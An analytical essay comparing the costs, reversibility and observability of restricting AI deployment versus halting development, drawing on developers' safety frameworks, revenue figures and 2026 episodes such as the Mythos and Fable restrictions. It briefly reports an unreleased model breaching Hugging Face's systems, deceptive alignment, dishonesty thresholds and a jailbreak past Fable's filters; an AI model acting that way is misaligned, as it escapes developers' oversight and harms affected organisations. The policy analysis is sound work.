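# Restricting AI deployment and halting AI development: cost, reversibility and credibility

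## The two responses and what developers have promised

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They test their models for dangerous abilities, and many have published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities will trigger which safeguards, restrictions or halts. Sometimes a model crosses a danger threshold before its developer has adequate safeguards. The developer then has two broad options, restricting the model's deployment or halting development.

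A developer can restrict deployment, which means keeping the model but limiting who outside the company may use it, or for what. It can also halt development, which means stopping some or all of the work that makes models more capable. A company may do both at once. A developer that only restricts deployment can still use the model internally, including to build the next one, while a developer that only halts development can go on selling whatever it has already built.

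Restricting deployment seems cheaper than halting development and more credible to outsiders, though this depends a good deal on which restriction is compared with which halt.

### Two ladders

Deployment restrictions, from lightest to heaviest:

1. Filters. Anyone may use the model, but it refuses certain requests, or separate classifier programs block them. Filters leak. In the jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) that OpenAI describes in *Path to Astra* (2026), its model Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
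2. Vetted customers only. The developer opens the model, or just its riskiest abilities, to people it has checked. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.
3. No release. The model stays inside the company.
4. Withdrawal. The developer takes back a model that customers already use, perhaps substituting a weaker one.

The ladder for development needs a little background. Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, and each practice setting for those tasks is an RL environment. Development halts then run as follows:

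1. One RL environment. The developer removes a single practice setting, say one that teaches the model to break into computers, and trains on the others.
2. One run. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold in August 2026 while smaller-scale training went on, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
3. All frontier training. The developer stops every run that would push past its best existing model, though small experiments continue.
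4. All capabilities research. The small experiments stop too, along with the search for better algorithms and the internal use of models for either purpose.

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which the company may not use a new model to improve later ones. It is one of the milder restrictions on AI development because it removes one input to research and lets the rest of the work continue.

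Comparisons between restricting deployment and halting development are fair only when the measures are of similar severity. A biology filter obviously costs less than closing a research division, but a year without a flagship release costs more than a week without one RL environment. It is more reasonable to compare withholding one model with stopping one training run, provided both last the same length of time, because a short halt can cost less than a long restriction.

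### If-then commitments

In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea that a developer should bind itself in advance, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI also credits METR with the idea in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more have since joined.

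People in the field call this kind of promise an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will not take step Z until safeguard Y is in place. The most demanding version is a halt promise, a public statement that the developer will stop development under a stated condition. Part of the appeal is that a company need not agree today that a danger is real, only decide what it would do if the evidence emerged.

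Much depends on how the "if" is defined. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out the options. A threshold in computing power is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing than expected. A risk threshold, such as a given probability of a given number of deaths, is closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, but they have decades of failure data, which AI developers lack. Most frameworks therefore use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do in tests. Meta uses a variant in which it first identifies catastrophic outcomes and then assesses whether the model would enable them.

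A promise to halt development needs a trigger that can occur before release and before any harm, and a capability threshold can be crossed that early. Its weakness is that the company normally runs and interprets the tests itself. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed only because it could not rule this out. This practice is cautious, but it still depends on the company's own judgment.

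### Why misuse goes with restriction and misalignment with halts

Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for harmful ends. It requires a user, so a developer can stop it by cutting off access, provided nobody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or uses means that its developer did not intend, requires no outside user. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Withholding the model from customers did not prevent the breach. OpenAI drew this distinction in *Path to Astra*, which says that safeguards against unauthorized actions by the model have to cover internal development as well as release. The same reasoning applies to autonomy, such as the ability to automate AI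 research, because that ability would first matter in the developer's internal use. METR adds that developers can detect and address some risks only during training, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims when observed but secretly pursues others.

### Twelve frameworks

In December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. All twelve frameworks had provisions for updating the policy itself.

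These texts match responses to dangers less strictly than the logic above would suggest, mainly because model weights can be stolen. A deployment restriction works only while the developer alone has the weights. If its security is too weak to prevent theft, each further gain in capability makes the eventual theft worse, so stopping development becomes a defense against misuse. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, built its policy on this point. It must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of deployment safeguards, and pause further capabilities work on the model if it cannot reach the required level of security.

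### The wording at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability creates an unprecedented route. The company defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta also has a two-step policy, while Google DeepMind uses a general test of acceptable risk.

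| Company | Condition for holding back release | Condition for stopping development | Dangers under the development clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (OpenAI) | High capability without sufficient safeguards | Critical capability, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (METR) | No internal finding that the safety case is adequate | Risk not "acceptable" for further development | Misuse, machine learning research |
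| Meta, as of December 2025 (METR) | High risk | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological |

OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "halt further development" for all three of its categories. A model that could help an expert create a novel pathogen would trigger a halt, although that is a misuse danger. So would a model that cut the time for a generational improvement to a fifth of its 2024 length and sustained that pace for several months. At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model only in the cybersecurity category, and only for large-scale internal use. High capability in AI self-improvement requires nothing beyond security controls.

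OpenAI's halt clause is ambiguous in two ways. Read literally, it requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, not until it has built them, though another passage does require safeguards during the development of a Critical model. The clause also doesn't define "further development", which could mean work on three things: the model in question, every model of similar strength, or all capabilities research. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra in August 2026, it paused the internal activities with Astra that fell short of new security requirements, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This fits one of the narrower readings of the clause. A Critical rating also does not permanently bar release, since OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3 (*Safety overview*, 2026).

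Google DeepMind's text lists circumstances in which the company will deem a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". It implies a halt if none of them holds, but doesn't explicitly say the company will stop. The list opens with "for example", so the company could find other grounds for going ahead. The commitment on deployment is firmer. The company releases a model externally only after an internal governance body has judged the safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) to be adequate. For models that could speed up AI research, large-scale internal use must pass the same review. OpenAI similarly requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability.

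Meta has the plainest wording, with "Do not release" at high risk and "Stop development" at critical risk. Both apply only to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons, so Meta's promise to halt covers misuse, not misalignment. Meta pauses development while it looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds the new threat scenarios to the framework and reassesses the model, perhaps at a lower risk level. If it finds none, it does not develop the model further until it has identified adequate mitigations. The halt applies to "the model", which puts it at about the second rung.

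### Firm undertakings and statements of intent

The clauses in METR's collection vary widely in strength. Some commit the company to an act. Amazon "will not deploy" a model whose risks its safeguards cannot handle, and Microsoft "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Others are closer to statements of intent. NVIDIA is counted among the eight because it refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but it does not say when that would be. Magic, a coding-AI company, mentions pausing as a worst case, but it also has one hard rule. If its models pass certain benchmark scores before its danger tests are ready, development halts until the tests are ready.

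xAI is unusual in setting numerical limits for deployment. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider could check limits like these, but a precise limit can still be weak, since a model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would pass.

OpenAI's clauses are firmly worded, but there are doubts about who applies them and what standard they set. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions and may accept whatever risk remains. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right as far as it goes, because a rule to wait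 for sufficient safeguards is only as strict as the standard for "sufficient".

All three companies also leave room for exceptions based on what competitors do. OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported, whereas its earlier policy ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it matches the security that similar models receive. Meta's critical threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which suggests that a second model with the same ability might not count. Because OpenAI's exception applies to release, a promise to restrict deployment is not necessarily firmer than a promise to halt development.

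Law has begun to make some of these promises binding. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to proceed with development, sale or use only if they have found the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment covers halting development as well as restricting deployment, although each company still defines what counts as acceptable.

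### Revisions since December 2025

METR's count reflects company policies at the time it was made. Anthropic has since changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in ways that affect how much anyone should trust a promise to halt. The Google DeepMind and Meta clauses above are given as they stood in December 2025, and either company may have amended them since.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, while stating that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In the governance framework's section on mitigations, OpenAI rules out deployment when the remaining risk is too high. On development, it writes only that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" when the risk is acceptable, so readers must infer that development would otherwise halt. The explicit clause on halting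 development is in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI designates the governance framework as its official framework under the Californian law, so its most direct promise to stop may have the weaker legal footing.

After Astra and the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and needed an approach extending beyond the current one. Axios described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Two later publications make the direction fairly clear. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and said that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides safeguards among research, internal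 deployment and external deployment. Requiring safety documentation before training continues would reverse the default in the 2025 clause, which lets training continue until a model proves Critical.

### Cost, reversibility and observability

Developers' written promises do not establish which response has the lower cost or is more credible. The cost includes the revenue, research time and competitive position that the developer gives up, as well as what its customers and the public lose. Cost comparisons mean little unless they cover responses of similar severity over similar periods.

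Both a response and the harm it is meant to prevent can be hard to reverse. A developer that reopens access or restarts a training run may not recover the customers or months it lost. Some harms cannot be undone once other people have the model or it has acted on its own, and a response that comes after them is too late, even if the developer loses little by it.

Observability is how much an outsider can check without taking the developer's word. Customers can see that a model is not on sale, but they cannot see that a training run has stopped. The public learned of OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 because OpenAI announced them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could see much more.

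## What restricting deployment costs

By the time a developer decides to withhold a model, it has already paid for the training, so a deployment restriction mostly costs it income that never arrives. The developer loses sales of the new model, may lose customers to rivals, and learns less about how the model behaves in everyday use. Meanwhile it still sells its older models, it can offer the new one to vetted customers, and its own staff can work with it. As a formula:

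Net cost = (S + L + F) − (O + V + U)

- S: sales the new model would have made on general release
- L: future sales lost because customers moved to a rival
- F: the value of the feedback that ordinary users would have given
- O: sales of older models to people who would otherwise have bought the new one
- V: sales of the new model to vetted customers
- U: extra internal work, done on computing capacity that customers would have used

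U covers only the extra work. Staff would use the model with or without a release, so most internal use does not change the cost of restricting deployment. That use matters a great deal when comparing restriction with a development halt, because a halt could end it.

Strictly, the sales terms should be profits, because a model with fewer customers needs fewer chips to run. Estimates based on revenue are therefore somewhat too high.

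### Six weeks without a new model

Anthropic published its accounts before its shares began trading in November 2026, which makes a worked example possible. Its revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day. Suppose that a withheld model would have raised revenue by 10%, after allowing for the older models it would have displaced (S minus O), and set the other terms to zero. Six weeks then cost

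$185 million × 0.10 × 42 ≈ $780 million.

The 10% is an assumption. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, tracks what American businesses pay for AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, accounted for 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic models in its first month or so. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to older Claude models, so Fable's net contribution was smaller. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable's share had stalled at about 11% by late August.

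By contrast, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% in part of a single quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, according to a press report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The new model can't account for all of that growth, so 35% is a high estimate of its effect.

| Revenue the model would have added | Six weeks withheld | One year withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $390 million | $3.4 billion |
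| 10% | $780 million | $6.7 billion |
| 35% | $2.7 billion | $23.6 billion |

These figures hold revenue at its third-quarter level, which is probably too low for a company that had just grown 47% in three months.

In the middle case, a six-week hold would have cost less than 5% of one quarter's revenue. Price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so the hold would have cost a little more than the company's ordinary discounting. If no expenses had fallen with sales, the hold would still have more than doubled the quarter's operating loss of $567 million.

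### Lost customers and missing feedback

The loss of customers is harder to estimate because it depends on which ones leave. The top 1% of spenders bring in about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to Ramp data in Fortune (2026). Losing a few of the largest customers could cost more than the whole $780 million.

But many buyers don't rush to adopt the newest model. The same data show frontier models' share of business usage falling from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The Ramp breakdown that Willison reproduced shows that the older Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of business spending on Anthropic's models in July. A developer loses less by holding back its next model if its customers are content with an older one.

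A developer that withholds a model for a few months, though, may no longer be able to charge a premium for it. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei was writing about training, but the same gap limits how long a withheld model stays better than rivals' products.

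Feedback has no market price, but the first days of Fable 5 give some idea of its value. Governments, outside organizations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's filters before its release on June 9, 2026. Within three days, the US government had learned of a way around them found by Amazon researchers. Users complained that the filters blocked too much. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic had also planned to hide from users when Fable refused requests about AI development, but dropped the plan after a backlash. Vetted customers can supply some of this feedback, but they are a selected group with little reason to behave like attackers.

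### What internal use is worth

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed published figures on internal use. By mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked.

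In a group of 1,000 researchers (a round number, not OpenAI's headcount), these numbers imply that the top tenth would use at least $700,000 of agent time a day and the next four-tenths at least $240,000. The total of $940,000 is a rough minimum, and is about a twentieth of the $18.5 million a day in lost sales in the Anthropic example. It values agent time at the price OpenAI could have charged someone else for the same service. The company presumably gets more than that out of the research, or it would do better to sell the capacity.

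It is uncertain how much more, because running time does not measure output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems and that its engineers shipped around eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that this suggests a helpful tool and not "a great leap". He has a point, because the figures measure code, and a company can produce far more code without its research going much faster. But AI only has to be a helpful tool to affect what a restriction costs, because developers can keep using it themselves while they withhold it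 from everyone else.

All these figures cover every model that staff use, including those already on sale, but the value of a withheld model depends on how much better it is than the released ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report describes an unreleased "Model 2" that brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so withholding it was not a safety restriction. The example still shows that a model can be useful to its developer without outside customers.

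Companies can also reassign computing capacity quickly. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra on August 7, the computing it gave to Astra-class models in the RL work it analyzed fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models. OpenAI was restricting its own staff, but companies would probably reassign chips that no longer serve customers just as fast.

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

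Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but declined to release it to the public, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, a program that gives selected organizations access for defensive cybersecurity. About 50 organizations could use the model at first, and Anthropic donated $100 million in access credits, according to the news summary *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organizations, the Center for AI Safety reported.

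Everyone else waited about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic kept developing models throughout the wait, including those it launched in June.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it could easily bear the cost. Its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. Its strongest class of model was on general sale for only three days that quarter, from June 9 to June 12. These figures don't show how much more Anthropic would have earned from a general release in April, but they do show that a leading developer can grow very fast without its best model on general sale.

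Publicity may also have offset some of the cost, which the formula doesn't account for. Gizmodo's *Class of AI Models Hyped as Scarily Powerful Apparently Scared the Government* called the April announcement "a sort of consciousness-raising campaign" about the dangers of frontier AI, and the model became a tabloid story. Any such gain would probably shrink if companies withheld models routinely.

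### The filtered Fable and the restricted Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable, which has strong filters, went on general sale, while Mythos, which has fewer, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. This restriction was much lighter than April's. Most customers could use the new model for all but certain kinds of request, and Anthropic kept most of the sales.

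The filters also had drawbacks. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which frustrated people doing legitimate security work. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attacks, a policy that "carries real costs for us with customers", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

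Anthropic has kept the split in later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went on general sale on September 1 while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners. Fable 5.2 followed at $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text by which developers charge) and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The restriction is not costing Anthropic much, since the company was able to improve Fable twice in under six months and cut its price by a fifth.

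Some of the harm from restricting deployment falls on outsiders, and developers have little financial reason to consider it because it never reaches their accounts. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Mythos is useful for finding flaws before attackers do, so every defender without access is somewhat less safe than it could be.

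### The US restrictions of June 2026

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user from both models but kept its other models on sale.

The government eased the restrictions in steps. On June 26 it approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American companies and federal agencies, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day after being unavailable for about 18 days. Some Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, waited longer for Mythos.

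At the second quarter's average revenue of $127 million a day, and with the same 10% assumption, Anthropic lost about $230 million over the 18 days. Fortune (2026) suggested at the time that OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing "billions in revenue" to a similar order. Even if Fable would have added 35% to revenue, Anthropic would have lost about $800 million, so an order would have to last much longer to cause a loss in the billions.

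*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the forecasting company FutureSearch's predictions for Anthropic before and after the order. The median forecast for annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion because the Opus and Sonnet models kept selling. But FutureSearch cut the chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and lowered its pessimistic valuation from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of these changes reversed when the government lifted the order. The figures are one forecaster's judgments, but the main point, that investors had learned the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice, is persuasive.

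Few American customers seem to have left for good. In August, 43.8% of US businesses paid Anthropic for AI, up 0.34 percentage points from July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. That figure excludes foreign customers, who had the most reason to look for another provider. It also counts businesses rather than dollars, so it wouldn't change if a large customer moved half its spending to a competitor.

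A short delay may postpone more sales than it prevents. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI's revenue still jumped after the July launch.

To get its models back, Anthropic accepted lasting obligations. It agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

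Development of other models continued during the suspension. Judging by Anthropic's *Newsroom*, Claude Sonnet 5 came out around the end of the suspension. Opus 5 followed on July 24. Both must have been well advanced in June. Reports that a successor to Fable finished training during the suspension are unconfirmed. However, the ban on foreign employees probably disrupted internal use of Fable and Mythos, which a developer's own restriction would normally not affect.

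### The hold on new releases, November 2026

On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. The pause has no announced end date. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the disclosure but treats the pause as lasting six weeks. That figure is the length of a separate delay in pretraining the next model, as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Lotz and Ortutay, 2026) reports.

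Customers have to wait for the next model, but they can still buy Fable 5.2. Nobody lost a model they were already using, so Anthropic avoided the harder task of recalling access. Amodei called the delays "costly" but gave no figure. If the hold lasts six weeks, the $780 million in the worked example is a reasonable first guess at the cost, though the true figure depends on how good the withheld models are.

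Amodei, who has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the hold, that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The essay covered much else, including proposals for legislation, so the rise alone is weak evidence of how investors viewed the hold.

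Lifland (2026) noted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that research continued. But Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while it strengthened its monitoring. It therefore gave up some of the model's internal value, which usually keeps the losses from restricting deployment small.

### When restriction stops being cheap

Each of these episodes lasted weeks or months, or left most of the product on sale. A longer and broader restriction would cut more of the sales revenue that pays for the computing that development needs.

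Anthropic could afford to go without one model for a long time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised a further $81 billion, according to Ortutay. If a model would have added 10% to revenue, going without it for a year would cost $6.7 billion at the third-quarter rate, or about 3% of that total. If Anthropic lost all its sales, the money would last a little over three years at the third-quarter rate of operating expenses, which was $17.5 billion a quarter.

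In practice the trouble would start earlier, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps rising steeply, which probably requires new models in such a competitive market. The average price that American businesses pay per million tokens fell by about 41% between March and September, according to Ramp's data. A developer that kept selling the same models would have to sell more and more tokens to keep its revenue constant, so O in the formula shrinks as the restriction continues.

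Raising money is the other weak point. If the June order had dragged on and delayed the share sale until 2027 or 2028, as in FutureSearch's worse scenarios, Anthropic would have had to wait for the $81 billion. That would have hurt development much more than losing a few weeks of Fable sales. Smaller developers would reach this point sooner because they have less cash and fewer older products.

A developer short of money would probably let its short-term computing contracts lapse first, since Anthropic says such contracts cost it significantly more than multi-year deals. The same chips can often serve customers or run experiments, so once the developer starts giving them up, its restriction on deployment also slows development.

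## What halting development costs

A developer that halts development loses research progress. This loss is harder to value than the sales it would lose by restricting deployment of a model it has already built, because AI research builds on itself. A better training algorithm lets the same chips produce a stronger model. Researchers use that model to write code and run experiments, which helps them find the next algorithm sooner. A temporary halt therefore delays every later step.

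### How lost time compounds

The simplest model of this is steady exponential growth:

E(t) = E₀ × G^t

Here E is algorithmic efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of each unit of training compute, t is time in years, and G is the factor by which E grows each year. A developer that stops everything for d years falls behind an otherwise identical rival in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of G^d.

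Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. For a complete stop of six weeks, this gives

6^(42/365) ≈ 1.23.

On the day the developer restarts, it needs 23% more computing than its rival to train an equally good model. If both then improve at the same rate, the developer stays six weeks behind and the rival stays 1.23 times as efficient, but the absolute gap in efficiency widens. Suppose both had an efficiency of 1 when the halt began. When it ends, the rival is at 1.23 and the developer is still at 1. A year later, the rival is at 7.4 and the developer is at 6.

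The sixfold figure is rough. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then modeled capability as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the computing used in training, k is how much capability extra computing buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To measure k, they compared models of different sizes that had the same training recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. They had only three families of Llama models from which to measure k, so their estimates of the yearly gain run from 1 (no improvement) to 50. A six-week stop could therefore leave a developer behind by a factor of anything from 1.00 to 1.57.

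Their central estimate is ninefold for the models with the best algorithms at each date, which would make the factor 1.29. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated about 3.5-fold, which would make the factor 1.16.

The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on the capability scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, six weeks of progress is about a ninth of that difference.

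### When AI does part of the research

The exponential model keeps G constant, but G should rise if AI does more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labor, both human and AI, and C is the computing available for research. If AI multiplies labor by m and the computing stays the same, progress speeds up by m^0.55. Applying that to the sixfold baseline gives these results for a six-week stop:

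| Research labor multiplied by | Speed of software progress | Gap after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.1× | 1.56 |
| 10 | 3.5× | 2.08 |

The developer loses six weeks in every case, but its rival does more in those weeks when progress is faster. The gap also grows if progress accelerates after the halt. A developer that restarts 23% behind and stays six weeks behind will be 56% behind once AI has quadrupled research labor at both companies.

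These figures leave out diminishing returns. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure how much AI was speeding up AI development there. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*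 (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully follow the reasoning.

Cotra argues that for overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because progress also comes from more computing for training. Research labor would have to rise four- to ninefold, because it is only one input to better algorithms, and perhaps tenfold after allowing for diminishing returns. Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

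Tadepalli disagrees about the cause of the acceleration. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments, and accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. On this view, keeping its newest model out of research loses a developer less than the other explanation implies, while switching off its research chips loses it more.

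### Which work stops

Few developers would halt all AI development. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's model of takeoff (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement) to compare narrower measures. In the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic announced this kind of delay in November, mainly to make time for security and alignment work. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give a delay of less than a week.

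In the exponential model, a developer that loses two and a half days falls behind by a factor of 1.01, compared with 1.23 for a complete stop. Researchers can spend the six weeks looking for better algorithms, running small experiments and doing RL on existing models, with help from the best AI they have. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year, more than half of the overall pace, even if training compute never grew.

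Longer limits on pretraining have the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but acknowledged that such a limit misses advances made outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged a simple version of the proposal useful but weaker than other ways of slowing down.

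A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model. If a model starts helping researchers two weeks late, its successor arrives somewhat late and then waits another two weeks. Lifland reports the effect on two milestones: a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it, and later "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate nearly all white-collar work. If a developer kept up a 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff, the first would arrive about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

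Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are fairly short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

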